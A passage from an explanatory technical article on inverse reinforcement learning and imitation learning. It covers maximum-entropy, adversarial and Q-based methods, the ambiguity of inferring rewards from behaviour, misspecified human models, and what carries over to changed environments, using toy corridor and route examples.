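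This is true of a policy that matches the counts. For the whole collection, Abbeel and Ng guarantee only that at least one policy does about as well as the demonstrator or better. A person inspecting the policies could pick one that does better, but the improvement would then come from that person's judgement.

Christiano also describes how matching can fail when the learner can't do everything the demonstrator does. Suppose a human playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the learner can't do. Collecting a star is then the most reliable way to tell the human's play from the learner's, so the weights reward it, and the learner may chase stars and score very few points in a game it could have played well. He suggests that the human stop collecting stars and demonstrate a style of play that the learner can match.

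### Maximum entropy

Matching counts leaves the learner's behaviour open, because many policies share the same counts. A demonstrator who spends half of each trip in the right lane and half in the middle lane has the same lane counts, apart from discounting, as a learner who tosses a coin before each trip and then never changes lane. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settle the matter by choosing, among all the distributions over runs that match the counts, the one with the highest *entropy*, meaning the one that is otherwise as undecided as possible. When actions have certain outcomes, this distribution is

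P(run) = exp(reward of the run) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(reward) over all possible runs. Runs with equal rewards are equally likely, and a better run is exponentially more likely than a worse one. The formula also works as a model of an imperfect demonstrator who usually, but not always, takes the better option. Learning then means choosing the reward weights under which the demonstrated runs are most probable.

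Consider a demonstrator who takes the short route to work nine times in ten and the long route once. A clone stores the probability 0.9. Under the maximum-entropy formula, the ratio of the two probabilities depends only on the difference in reward:

exp(r_short − r_long) = 0.9 / 0.1 = 9

so r_short − r_long = ln 9, or about 2.2. The absolute level remains unknown, since rewards of 0 and −2.2 fit exactly as well as 100 and 97.8.

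Training finds this gap by following the slope of the log-likelihood, which is the demonstrator's feature counts minus the model's expected feature counts. With a gap of 0, the model gives the short route a probability of 0.5, which is 0.4 below the demonstrator's rate of 0.9, so training widens the gap. The probability rises to 0.88 at a gap of 2 and to 0.9 at 2.2, where the adjustment stops. If the demonstrator had taken the short route ten times out of ten, the gap would grow without limit unless something restricted the size of the rewards.

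At a single fork, the clone and the reward learner hold the same information in different forms. They differ when features connect one choice to another. If the long route is one kilometre longer and the reward depends only on distance, each extra kilometre lowers the reward by 2.2. At a new fork where one road is two kilometres longer, the reward model therefore predicts the shorter road with odds of 81 to 1. The clone makes no prediction for that fork, although the reward model's prediction is only as good as the assumption about distance.

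Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to over 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each route with 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns, and predicted the routes of 7,403 trips from their start and end points.

| Model | Average share of the route predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
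| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin reward | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Reward inferred from single choices | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The improvements are statistically significant but small, and assuming that drivers take the fastest route already achieves most of the accuracy. The comparison didn't include a policy cloned from the demonstrations.

### Training against a classifier

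The methods so far run a full planning or reinforcement-learning computation for each new guess at the reward, which is too slow for a robot with many joints. Adversarial methods update the reward and the policy in turn, a little at a time. GAIL trains a classifier D(s, a), the *discriminator*, to estimate the probability that a state-action pair came from the demonstrator, by maximising

E_demonstrator[log D(s, a)] + E_learner[log(1 − D(s, a))]

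In GAIL, reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximise the sum of log D(s, a) over a run, plus an entropy bonus. Christiano describes Abbeel and Ng's method as a game against a classifier, and this description fits GAIL even better.

*Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL) changes the policy's reward to log D − log(1 − D). Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) explain in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* that, with a perfect discriminator, this reward equals the log of the ratio between how often the demonstrator produces a state-action pair and how often the learner does. If a pair makes up 30% of the demonstrator's steps and 10% of the learner's, D is 0.75 and the reward is ln 3, or about 1.1.

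Once the learner matches the demonstrator, D is one half everywhere. In GAIL, the reward is then the same for every pair, so it no longer contains anything about what the demonstrator wants, and the policy is all that training leaves behind. AIRL avoids this by building the discriminator from a candidate reward f:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s))

With this form, D equals one half only if f(s, a) = log π(a|s). At the fork, f is ln 0.9 for the short route and ln 0.1 for the long one, so the gap is again ln 9. The full method also splits f into a reward and a correction for what comes next, in the hope that the reward will carry over to new environments.

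Gendron, Zhang and Liu (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, observe that alternating between updating the reward and updating the policy often makes training unstable. They show that the main non-adversarial alternatives all maximise the likelihood of the demonstrator's behaviour, as Ziebart and colleagues did. They propose a method that guarantees that this likelihood increases at each update, and report that it matches or beats the leading methods on simulated robots and on a model of real animal behaviour.

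### Fitting Q directly

IQ-Learn, which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2021, has no separate reward model and no discriminator. It relies on a "soft" version of the value function that suits a demonstrator who chooses by the maximum-entropy rule:

V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)) and π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Any Q implies a reward, because the Bellman equation can run backwards: r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γV(s′), averaged over the next states s′. A search over Q functions can therefore replace the search over rewards. In its simplest form, the objective rewards a Q function for giving the demonstrator a high return compared with the best that any policy could get from the same starting state s₀. With entropy counted as part of the return, that best is V(s₀), so the method maximises

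E_demonstrator[Σₜ γᵗ × φ(Q(sₜ, aₜ) − γV(sₜ₊₁))] − E[V(s₀)]

where φ is a function that penalises large rewards (it has nothing to do with the features above).

If we leave out the penalty, so that φ(x) = x, the terms regroup. Each −γV(sₜ₊₁) pairs with the next step's Q, and −V(s₀) pairs with the first, which leaves the sum of γᵗ × (Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)). By the formula for π, this is the sum of γᵗ × log π(aₜ|sₜ), the discounted log-likelihood of the demonstrator's actions. Without the penalty, IQ-Learn is therefore behavioural cloning in different notation. The penalty sets it apart by limiting the implied rewards, which links the values of successive states and so uses the recorded transitions. IQ-Learn can run on recorded data alone or also use the learner's own experience.

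### One problem, several divergences

Ghasemipour and colleagues put the families into a common form by writing each method as minimising a divergence between the demonstrator and the learner. In the table, "pairs" means the distribution of state-action pairs over a run. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric divergence based on KL.

| Method | What it minimises |
|---|---|
| Cloning | KL(demonstrator's actions‖learner's actions), averaged over the demonstrator's states |
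| DAgger | the same, averaged over the states collected during training |
| GAIL | Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of pairs, less an entropy bonus |
| AIRL | KL(learner's pairs‖demonstrator's pairs) |
| FAIRL | KL(demonstrator's pairs‖learner's pairs) |

Cloning and AIRL differ in two ways: AIRL also compares how often each state occurs, and it takes the KL divergence in the opposite order. Ghasemipour and colleagues devised FAIRL to find out which difference matters. It keeps cloning's order but compares pairs. By the chain rule for KL divergence,

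KL(demonstrator's pairs‖learner's pairs) = KL(demonstrator's states‖learner's states) + the cloning objective

FAIRL therefore adds exactly one term to cloning, a penalty for missing the states where the demonstrator spends time.

They compared the methods on four simulated walking and running tasks. These are the average returns when each policy takes its most likely action:

| Task | Cloning, 4 runs | AIRL, 4 runs | FAIRL, 4 runs | Cloning, 32 runs | DAgger, 32 runs |
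|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −62 | 8,043 | 7,924 | 872 | 8,418 |
| Ant | 82 | 6,024 | 6,607 | 147 | 6,978 |
| Walker | 1,804 | 3,979 | 4,297 | 726 | 4,874 |
| Hopper | 1,435 | 3,393 | 3,379 | 2,253 | 3,460 |

FAIRL and AIRL minimise the KL divergence in opposite directions, yet they perform about equally well, and both do far better than behavioural cloning. Their advantage over cloning can be explained by matching the expert's state distribution, but not by the direction of the divergence. DAgger's results are consistent with this, since it trains on states the learner visits without inferring a reward.

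The size of the gap is less reliable. The researchers kept only one step in every 20 of each demonstration, which is standard in this line of work but leaves a clone with little data. The other learners could make up for this by practising in the simulator. Each figure also averages only three training runs, and the clone's score on Walker fell when it had eight times as many demonstrations.

The order of the divergence may matter more when there are several good ways to do a task, which the walking tasks couldn't test. In *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) argue that both cloning and GAIL tend to interpolate between the different ways. If a demonstrator passes a tree on the left half the time and on the right half the time, a clone with a single-peaked action distribution may steer into the tree. Ke and colleagues recommend the order that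 AIRL uses, which lets the learner settle on one side.

### Turning a clone into a reward

Watson, Huang and Heess, in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, go directly from a clone to a reward. They start from a form of reinforcement learning in which the learner maximises its return but pays for straying from a reference policy p, which here chooses uniformly at random. A temperature α sets the price. The best policy is then

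π(a|s) = p(a|s) × exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / α)

Normally one calculates π from Q. Watson and colleagues solve for Q instead, which gives Q(s, a) = α log(π(a|s)/p(a|s)) + V(s). Putting this into the Bellman equation gives the reward:

r(s, a) = α log(π(a|s)/p(a|s)) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

The two V terms are a form of *reward shaping*. Over a whole run, V(s) − γE[V(s′)] sums to an amount that depends only on the starting state, so removing it doesn't change which policy is best. The remaining term, α log(π/p), is a reward for which the clone is already optimal, and the learner can calculate it from the clone's probabilities alone.

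At the fork, p is one half for each route. With α = 1, the short route earns ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59, and the long route earns ln(0.1/0.5), or −1.61. The difference is again ln 9.

In general, the reward is positive for the demonstrator's usual actions and negative for other actions in the same states. It should be zero in states the demonstrator never visited, which gives a learner in one of those states an incentive to return to the demonstrated ones. An ordinary network won't produce this zero, because its output far from the data is arbitrary and often extreme. Watson and colleagues therefore use an architecture whose output returns to p away from the demonstrations.

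Further training uses a lower temperature. Halving the temperature at the fork, with the same reference policy, raises the odds of the short route from 9:1 to 81:1. The refined policy thus follows the demonstrator's habits, good or bad, more consistently than the demonstrator did.

In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) applied an improved version to π0.5, a large pretrained model for controlling robots. They left the large model unchanged and trained a small policy alongside it, and the robot carried out the average of the two actions. On six simulated manipulation tasks, the combination never did worse than the original model, and it succeeded at least 90% of the time on five. Success at threading a needle-like part through a hole rose from 14% to 92%. On a long assembly task, the combination made no significant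 progress.

A comparison learner had the same small network, demonstrations and initial cloning, but received only a signal for completing the task. It learned more slowly on all six tasks. Since it also lacked the penalty for deviating from the cloned policy, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the inferred reward. Both learners relied on the simulator to end a run on success, information the demonstrations don't supply.

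A real robot arm reached near-perfect performance at pushing a cube along a marked track after about 28 minutes of practice. With the same number of additional steps from a human demonstrator, π0.5 reached only about 50%. This is a good reason for a team with a capable clone and a robot that can practise safely to stop collecting demonstrations. Scherer and colleagues warn that a weak clone gives a weak reward, and that the method reinforces faults such as hesitation.

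### What inference needs that cloning doesn't

To infer a reward from actions, a learner needs a model of how the demonstrator chooses. Ng and Russell assume that the demonstrator chooses optimally, while Ziebart and colleagues assume that the probability of a run increases exponentially with its reward. Behavioural cloning doesn't need such a model, because it can learn that the demonstrator takes the short route nine times as often as the long one without explaining why.

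Different models can give different rewards for the same demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch of road. Suppose drivers use each route a third of the time. A model that compares whole routes gives all three the same reward. Another common model assumes that drivers choose at each junction according to the best route still available. Two thirds of the drivers take the shared road at the first junction, so this model gives each of the two routes along it a reward that is higher than the third route's by ln 2, or about 0.7.

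Abbeel and Ng's guarantee demands less of the demonstrator. It holds whether or not the demonstrator is rational, because it only covers matching the demonstrator's return, but it requires features that can express the true reward.

Most of these methods also need access to the environment. Abbeel and Ng solve a reinforcement-learning problem in every round, Ziebart and colleagues need the road map, and adversarial learners have to act in their environment. Sun and van der Schaar note that work on reward inference commonly assumes unlimited practice of this kind. Some versions use only recorded data, but they can't try actions the demonstrator didn't take, so they remain tied to the recorded situations, much as a cloned policy is.

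## How much of a demonstrator's goal does behaviour reveal?

Behaviour can leave a goal ambiguous for two reasons. Different rewards may lead a rational demonstrator to the same actions. If the demonstrator may not be rational, an odd action can also reflect an odd goal or a mistake. Watching the demonstrator in more situations can narrow down the possible rewards, but it can't by itself separate goals from mistakes.

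### Rewards that fit a rational demonstrator

Suppose an observer knows that the demonstrator in the corridor is perfectly rational and has a discount of 0.9. A reward for taking the parcel and a reward for reaching cell 5 explain the walks equally well, because both happen in the same step. Any run in this corridor gets the same score under both rewards, so watching more walks there won't show which one is the demonstrator's goal. The observer can also add a penalty for entering cell 1, and a penalty of 500 fits as well as one of 5 because the demonstrator never goes there.

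Adding a constant c to every step's reward also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged if runs never end, because it adds c/(1 − 0.9), or 10c, to every return. But runs in the corridor end when the walker takes the parcel, so a large enough c makes staying in the corridor worth more than finishing. With c = 0.2, pacing back and forth forever is worth 2, while taking the parcel from cell 4 is worth only 1.2. Any c below about 0.11, including negative values, still fits the walks.

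A more general change is *potential-based shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. The terms that Watson and colleagues removed from their reward are an example. Shaping assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state and replaces the reward for moving from s to s′ with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where the potential is zero once a run has ended. Over a whole run, the added terms come to

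[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The terms γΦ(s₁), γ²Φ(s₂) and so on each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and it depends only on where the run starts. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

The shaped reward can look very different from the original. If we use the demonstrator's values in the corridor as the potential, every step to the right earns 0, even the one that takes the parcel (1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0). A step to the left earns between −0.19 and −0.07, depending on the cell. A reward that only penalises steps to the left therefore explains the walks as well as one that only rewards taking the parcel.

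### Which ambiguities are harmless

An observer often doesn't need the exact reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what various kinds of evidence leave undetermined about the reward, given unlimited data and a correct model of how the data are generated. Evidence is good enough for a particular use if all the rewards that fit it give the same result there.

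| What the observer knows exactly | What remains open about the reward |
|---|---|
| Every optimal action in every state | any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| The action probabilities of a demonstrator who makes random mistakes | shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action |
| The Q function | moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action |
| How often a person prefers one stretch of behaviour to another, with random mistakes | rewards for steps that can't happen |

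The second row assumes a particular pattern of mistakes. A *Boltzmann-rational* demonstrator takes each action with probability proportional to exp(β × Q), where Q is the action's value if the best possible behaviour follows it, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. With β = 10, such a demonstrator in the corridor steps right about 6.7 times as often as left in cell 4, but only 4.7 times as often in cell 2. These frequencies show how much worse the step left is in each cell. A perfect demonstrator never steps left, so it doesn't reveal the size of this difference and tells the observer less about the reward than a demonstrator who errs in a known way.

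Nearly all these ambiguities are harmless for finding the best policy in the same environment. The main exception arises when a person compares runs without ever making a mistake. Their answers give only the order of the runs, but choosing between a safe action and a gamble also requires knowing how much better one run is than another.

The ambiguity matters more when the learner can't find the best policy. Suppose one walker slips into cell 1 once and then fetches the parcel, while another paces between cells 3 and 4 forever. Under the true reward, the first walker ranks higher. Adding a penalty of 500 for entering cell 1 leaves the best policy unchanged but ranks the pacer higher. Skalse and colleagues point out that practical reinforcement learning often falls short of the best policy, so it may be wise to preserve the whole ranking.

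It also matters when the environment changes. Suppose the floor is slippery, and a step from cell 4 reaches the parcel four times in five. A reward of 1 for taking the parcel then has the same expected value per attempt as a reward of 0.8 for every attempt, successful or not. If the floor becomes more slippery and only one attempt in ten succeeds, the value of cell 4 under the true reward, the one for taking the parcel, drops from about 0.98 to 0.53. Under the reward for attempts, it rises to about 4.2, because the walker makes more attempts before succeeding. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the transitions differ between two environments, one can choose any expected values for the second and find a reward that produces them while fitting the first perfectly. The proof relies on rewards that can depend on the outcome of a step as well as on the action.

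### Watching in several environments

Rewards that are equivalent in one environment can differ in another, so an observer can tell them apart by changing the environment. If someone moves the parcel to cell 1, a demonstrator in cell 2 who wants the parcel will step left, while one who wants to reach cell 5, or who only avoids steps to the left, will step right. Not every change would work. For example, starting the demonstrator in cell 3 with the parcel still in cell 5 wouldn't distinguish these goals.

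*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that, for demonstrators who follow the maximum-entropy rule, behaviour in two environments with suitably different discounts or transitions is typically enough to identify the reward. The shaping terms that cancel in an environment depend on its discount and transitions, so a term can remain undetected only if it cancels in both environments.

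*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly concludes that the behaviour of at least two experts who share a reward determines that reward up to a constant, if their environments are sufficiently different. One expert is enough if the environment changes over time and the expert adapts. The paper also proves that identification can fail when the state includes exogenous variables, which the actions don't influence. For example, a driver's steering won't show that she loves sunshine, because it doesn't change the weather.

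### When the demonstrator may be irrational

These results assume that the observer knows how the demonstrator chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They model a person as a reward and a *planner*, a function that maps a reward to a policy. The planner contains all the person's reasoning ability, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy and must infer both the reward and the planner from it.

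The split isn't unique. At least three planners and rewards produce the demonstrator's policy in the corridor:

| Planner | Reward | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: maximises the return | +1 for taking the parcel | steps right |
| Anti-rational: minimises the return | −1 for taking the parcel | steps right |
| Indifferent: outputs "step right" for any reward | 0 for every step | steps right |

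The anti-rational walker hates the parcel but plans so badly that it always heads straight for the parcel. This explanation is absurd, but moving the parcel won't rule it out, because the rational and the anti-rational walker will both go to the new location. An indifferent planner can likewise output whatever the demonstrator does in every new environment. More observation therefore doesn't help identify the goal, though it does help when the demonstrator is known to be rational.

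Any reward is compatible with any policy, because there is always a planner that outputs that policy whatever the reward is. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply a result by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards to show that, for any policy an assistant follows, there is a reward under which its loss is at least half the largest loss possible for any policy under any reward. Observing the person doesn't rule that reward out.

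### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward, and argue that it doesn't select the right pair:

1. Applying the planner to the reward yields the policy. A program for the pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone.
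2. Some absurd pairs are hardly any longer than that. The indifferent planner with a reward of zero is one. Another has a planner that considers only the next step, and a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else.
3. Turning a rational pair into an anti-rational one takes only two minus signs, so the two programs have about the same length.
4. A pair that people would consider reasonable needs extra information, because it must specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes and how large they are.

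The first three steps hold for any programming language in which operations such as changing a sign are short. The fourth step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that judgements of rationality are complicated and variable. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner has to reproduce such details and mark them as errors. People also disagree about what counts as an error. Psychologists have found differences between cultures and within them, and some participants changed their minds after hearing an argument.

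The main conclusion doesn't depend on the conjecture. If a reasonable pair turned out to be as short as the absurd ones, simplicity would still give a learner no basis for choosing it over them. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't help either. Requiring the planner and the reward to be similarly complex would exclude these absurd pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect that one could build others by spreading the complexity between the two parts.

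### When the model of the demonstrator is slightly wrong

In practice, researchers pick a model of how the demonstrator chooses actions and hope it is close enough. The model is *misspecified* if the demonstrator chooses them differently.

Steinhardt and Evans consider a writer who has nine days to finish a tedious paper. Working gives her a reward of −1, and the learner has to infer the reward R she attaches to finishing. Finishing early is slightly better than finishing late. A rational writer would therefore do the work on the first day if R is greater than 1, and never otherwise, but this writer waits until the last day.

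Hyperbolic discounting, in which the near future counts for disproportionately more than the distant future, can explain the delay. Suppose anything d days away counts 1/(1 + d) as much as it would today, the work itself is worth −1 to her, and the reward R is 2.4 and arrives the day after she does the work. Working today is then worth −1 + 2.4/2 = 0.2, while planning to work tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.4/3 = 0.3. So she puts the work off each day, even though she cares about the paper more than twice as much as she dislikes the work. On the last day she cannot delay any longer, and she does the work because 0.2 is better than nothing.

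Steinhardt and Evans ran a learner that modelled a writer's behaviour as rational with some random noise. After she had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to R being less than 1, meaning that she didn't care enough about the paper to do the work. When she finished on the last day, it attributed her whole sequence of actions to noise, and its estimate of R returned to roughly where it had started. A second learner, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting, never assigned a high probability to R being less than 1.

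Wrong assumptions about what people know have similar effects. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes she knew it was closed will infer that she wanted a walk. A learner can make such errors and still predict behaviour well. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who does 99 days of boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring work predicts her actions correctly 99% of the time. A model with the right goal but a few errors about how the work leads to it can easily predict her actions less accurately.

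### How much error can a model tolerate?

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out exactly which errors the standard models can tolerate. A learner that assumes an optimal demonstrator can't tolerate any, since it has to treat every slip as intended. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers a reward with the right optimal policies as long as the demonstrator takes every action with some probability and, in each state, takes the best actions most often. The inferred reward ranks all policies correctly only if the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, although the learner can be wrong about β.

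This condition covers many kinds of careless behaviour but not the procrastinating writer, whose most common action is the wrong one. The learner must also know the demonstrator's discount and the transitions exactly. The paper suggests that approximate knowledge of these would presumably give approximately correct results, but leaves the question open.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, later showed that this is not guaranteed. They use a distance between rewards that is 0 when two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite ways. However small the error in the discount or the transitions, no bound below 0.5 holds for the distance between the inferred reward and the true one, and two rewards 0.5 apart have little in common. Small errors in the observed policy can be even worse,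 because then the distance is not guaranteed to be below 1.

A small error in the policy can reverse which action the inferred reward favours. If a Boltzmann-rational driver at a fork takes the short route 50.1% of the time, the learner infers that the short route is very slightly better. At 49.9%, it infers the opposite. The driver's behaviour is almost the same in both cases, but an agent that maximises the inferred reward will take the short route in the first case and the other route in the second.

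An error in the discount has a large effect if it stops a large shaping term from cancelling. Suppose the learner assumes a discount of 0.9, but the correct discount is 0.899. A potential of 1,000 in cell 3 and zero elsewhere cancels completely at 0.9. At 0.899, it leaves a reward of 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 for entering cell 3, which is as much as the parcel is worth.

Both examples are special cases. The fork example requires a driver who is almost indifferent, and the corridor example requires enormous hidden rewards that nearly cancel. The theorems show that a learner can't rule out such cases if almost any reward is possible, but not that they are common. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of these results, provided the true reward is still among them.

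Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, although they too begin with a negative result. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they construct a demonstrator whose policy is arbitrarily close to the learner's model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The demonstrated actions are even the most likely ones for this demonstrator. The construction greatly raises the probability of actions in tiny intervals around the recorded ones. Hong and colleagues think a real person is unlikely to deviate from the model at exactly those points.

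They then prove that the expected squared error in the reward's parameters is at most

(2/c) × KL(demonstrator's actions‖model's actions)

averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. With this bound, halving the model's error halves the maximum error in the reward. It requires that only one set of reward parameters fits the data, and that both policies are strongly *log-concave* in those parameters, with c measuring how strongly. Log-concavity roughly means that as the reward for one option rises, an action that has become less attractive never becomes more attractive again. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better shouldn't make them switch to vanilla. Many biases seem to satisfy this, but the paper also gives a simple navigation task in which it fails.

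For people who are short-sighted or have false beliefs about the transitions, Hong and colleagues bound the KL divergence by the size of the bias. These bounds can be loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discounts of 0.9 and 0.89, the bound allows a divergence of up to 7.3, enough for very different behaviour.

Their experiments were more encouraging. In three grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game of landing a spacecraft, the reward error was smaller when the model's error was smaller. One test used data from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. Hong and colleagues cloned a policy from these runs to represent the human demonstrator. The reward error fell steadily as they shifted the learner's model from near-optimal play towards this clone.

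In all these tests, the unknown reward was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. Skalse and Abate object that several rewards fit the data in most real problems, and that two rewards with nearly the same parameters can rank policies in opposite ways, for instance if the parameters are close to zero and have opposite signs. Their results cover almost any reward, while the tests cover a narrow, well-behaved family, so the two are compatible. An engineer who knows the goal except for a few numbers can reasonably expect a better model of people to give a better reward, but someone who wants to infer everything a person cares about can't rely on that.

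### The easy goal inference problem

More data and computing power may not remove these difficulties. Christiano's *easy goal inference problem* assumes unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considers this problem wide open.

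Christiano argues that to improve on imitation, inverse reinforcement learning has to identify which parts of a person's behaviour are mistakes and leave them out. In most of machine learning a more accurate model is a better one, but even a perfectly accurate model of a person's behaviour only lets a system do exactly what that person would do. He therefore calls the model of mistakes "the main affair". Predictive accuracy doesn't help to find this model, because a model that treats a lost chess game as a mistake and one that treats it as what the player wanted can predict the same moves.

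He also doubts that anyone can write such a model down. Human decisions come from a complicated mix of processes shaped by evolution, and a model of how they depart from the pursuit of fixed goals may be as complicated as a full model of human behaviour. A principled answer to what the brain optimises might be "reproductive success", which isn't what anyone is looking for. Cognitive science might even conclude that the question has no well-defined answer.

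Christiano acknowledges that the argument is weaker for narrow tasks. People are nearly rational when they drive from one place to another, and a simple model of their errors is good enough. He doesn't expect such a model to work for designing a city or running a company. The problem also doesn't arise for a system that only needs to perform as well as its demonstrator. He still regards inferring what users want as a promising approach to controlling AI, partly because researchers can build and test such systems now.

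### Adding assumptions

People often agree when they infer someone's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation, such as which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few of them, combined with enough data, would let us infer goals. The condition that people take the best actions most often is one such assumption, and it rules out the anti-rational walker.

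Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a learner can work out a demonstrator's biases from data with only a few such assumptions. They represented the planner as a neural network that takes a map and a reward and outputs a policy. They assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way on similar tasks, and tried two ways of separating the planner from the reward:

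- The learner knows the true reward for some tasks. It trains the planner on those and then uses it to infer the remaining rewards.
- The learner knows no rewards but assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. It first trains the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent, and then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

The demonstrators were simulated agents in random 14-by-14 grid worlds. Some were optimal, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation by nearby rewards. Each type also had a noisy version. The learner received 8,000 demonstrated policies. In the first method, it also received the rewards for 7,000 of them. The score is the share of the maximum true reward that an optimal planner earns when it plans with the inferred reward.

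| How the learner modelled the demonstrator | Average score |
|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 67.0% |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Network that learned the biases, with some known rewards | 89.5% |
| Network that learned the biases, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| The same, without the optimal starting point | 2.6% |
| Exact planning algorithm, without learned biases | 71.9% |

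Learning the biases worked better on average than assuming the wrong ones. The 2.6% score supports Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because the learner had the same demonstrations but no reason to prefer a nearly rational planner to an absurd one.

Shah and colleagues nevertheless describe their findings as mixed, because neural networks are imprecise planners. With an optimal demonstrator, the exact planning algorithm scored 98.1%, compared with 86.9% and 88.5% for the two methods that learned biases. They conclude that the loss from imprecise planning is much larger than the benefit of learning the biases. The scores averaged over all the demonstrators suggest a milder conclusion, because on that measure the exact algorithm did much worse than both methods. The study can't show whether the approach works for people, who may have different biases in different tasks and won't provide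 thousands of complete policies.

### Other kinds of evidence

An observer can also ask people what they want, including in situations that haven't come up, such as whether the walker would still go to cell 5 if the parcel were somewhere else. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of information reduces the ambiguity about the goal if each rules out possible goals that the other doesn't. But within a single environment, most of the sources they studied leave similar ambiguities.

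Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem of unknown rationality. Christiano's table of everything a person would do already includes their answers to every possible question. Inferring goals from those answers requires assuming something about how the two are related, for instance that people usually know what they want and say so. This is often more plausible than assuming that people act optimally. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which question order changed people's answers about their own values, so this assumption is also only approximately true.

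How a person reaches a decision is also evidence of their goal. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who holds a very strong hand and calls a confident opponent. She may want to win money and have worked out from her cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. These goals are opposites, but they lead to the same call. If she were a computer program, someone could read the code to see whether it calls when it predicts a win or a loss. That works only if the variables mean what their names suggest, and nobody has similar labels for the human brain.

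## What carries over when the surroundings, the rewards or the learner change?

Suppose someone moves the parcel in the corridor to cell 1, while the learner still starts in cell 2. The clone steps right, as the demonstrator always did, and its run ends in cell 5 without the parcel. A learner that uses the old Q table also goes right, because the table still gives 0.81 for stepping right and 0.656 for stepping left, although the correct value of stepping left is now 1. A learner that inferred the reward "take the parcel" replans with the new map and has the parcel after one step. But a learner that inferred "reach cell 5", which explains the demonstrations equally well, also replans and walks right.

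The learner might also start in cell 1, where the observer never saw the demonstrator. Or its controls might be reversed, so that "right" moves it left, just as a robot with a different body might respond differently to the same command.

| What the learner kept | Parcel in cell 1 | Start in cell 1 | Controls reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied actions | misses the parcel | depends on the network | walks away from the parcel |
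| Old Q table | misses the parcel | takes the parcel | walks away from the parcel |
| "Take the parcel", replanned | takes the parcel | takes the parcel | takes the parcel |
| "Reach cell 5", replanned | misses the parcel | takes the parcel | takes the parcel |

A policy and a Q function both depend on the environment they were learned in. The 0.81 in the table, for example, combines what the parcel is worth with how far away it was. A reward leaves out the distance, so a learner that has inferred the correct reward can combine it with a new map.

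The two kinds of learner differ most when the demonstrations show only one version of the task. If the demonstrator had fetched parcels from many cells, and the clone's input showed where the parcel was, the clone could have learned to step towards it. But a reward learner whose only input is the cell number can't represent the difference between "take the parcel" and "reach cell 5". Both kinds of learner depend on demonstrations that vary the things that will change later.

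### Rewards tied to the old controls

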